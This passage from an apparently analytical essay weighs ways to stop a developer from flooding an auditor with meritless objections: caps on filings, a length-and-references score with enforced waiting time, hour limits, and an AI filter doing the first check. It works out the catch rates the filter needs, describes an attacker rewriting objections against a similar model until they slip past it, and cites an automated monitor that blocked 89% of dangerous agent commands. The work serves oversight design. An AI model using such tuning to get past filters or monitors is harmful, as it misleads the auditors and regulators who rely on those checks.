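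A cap should work better in an audit, where there is a single developer known to the auditor. If the developer could file only ten objections a quarter, its gain in the main example would be at most $4,500, or $1,000 with the one-hour check. However, it could make each objection longer or combine four into one. Naito describes similar behavior by patent applicants. After the European Patent Office began charging more for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept their protection just as broad. Patent descriptions have grown longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but effectively not for length.

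Naito proposes scoring submissions on several features that a computer can count, such as length and number of references. To get the score, Naito would divide each feature by its median for past submissions, then multiply together the ratios above 1. A submission with twice the median on three features would score 8 (2 × 2 × 2), and one with ten times the median on one feature would score 10. Submissions with high scores could still go ahead, but a person with a verified identity would have to spend time waiting for each one.

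Naito argues that waiting is fairer than a fee because people's wealth differs far more than their time does. A developer could still pay people to wait. At $30 an hour, a one-hour wait would raise its cost per challenge only from $50 to $80. That is too little to stop forty challenges worth up to $500 each, though the developer would have difficulty finding enough people for forty thousand. Naito also acknowledges that nobody has tested the score against the time reviews actually take.

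Limiting the hours the auditor spends answering objections would be harder to evade. The developer could rank its objections, and the auditor could answer them in that order for up to 100 hours, then publish her report with the unanswered ones attached. Long objections would only use up the developer's own allowance, and filing more would not delay the report. The main risk is that a developer with many sound objections would run out of hours, so the contract could let it ask a referee for more.

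### Letting AI do the first check

An AI filter could save the auditor the hour she spends on each first check. If it cost almost nothing to run and also caught 80% of meritless challenges, each one would take her 2 hours on average, and the developer's net gain would fall to $50. To make the attack unprofitable, the filter would have to catch more than:

*1 − (cost of making a challenge ÷ its value to the attacker if the auditor answers it in full)*

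In the main example, that is 1 − $50/$500, or 90%. The table shows how the requirement rises as challenges get cheaper or the attacker has more to hide.

| | $100,000 violation | $1 million violation |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge costs $50 | 90% | 99% |
| Challenge costs $5 | 99% | 99.9% |

Catching 99% of weak challenges is difficult without also rejecting many sound ones. A filter that rejected every challenge would meet any target in the table, so an overseer judging a filter needs to know both how many weak challenges it catches and how many sound ones it rejects.

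Schmitz and colleagues report neither figure for the governments' AI tools. Most of those tools handle a single step, such as detecting fake medical certificates in Brazil or summarizing the mood of public comments on local plans in the UK. Anthropic's automated check on AI agents blocked 89% of dangerous commands in its study, but recognizing a weak complaint is a different task and may depend on facts that are not in the text.

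An attacking developer could also run its objections through a model similar to the filter and rewrite them until they passed. If this cut the filter's catch rate from 95% to 60%, a meritless challenge would take the auditor an average of 4 hours instead of half an hour. Honest challengers would be less likely to rewrite their objections, so the filter could eventually reject more honest challengers than attackers.

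Somebody therefore has to check the filter, and that takes time too. Suppose it catches 90% of meritless challenges and the auditor fully reviews a tenth of its rejections. Her average time per challenge rises from 1 hour to 1.9 hours, so the attack becomes profitable again, at $45 per challenge. A fixed number of spot checks would prevent this, but a few would reveal little. If 5% of rejections were wrong, she would need to review 59 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, which would take 590 hours.

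Mixing in old challenges whose correct outcome she already knows would be cheaper. Naito suggests planting errors to test human reviewers, and the same method should work for an AI filter. She would need to keep adding recent examples, since a filter that does well on last year's challenges may do badly on this year's.

A regulator that used an AI developer's model to sort complaints about that developer would be relying on the company it was supposed to oversee. Even without deliberate bias, the model might share the blind spots that caused the complaints. The regulator could also run another company's model and have a person read any complaint on which the two disagreed.
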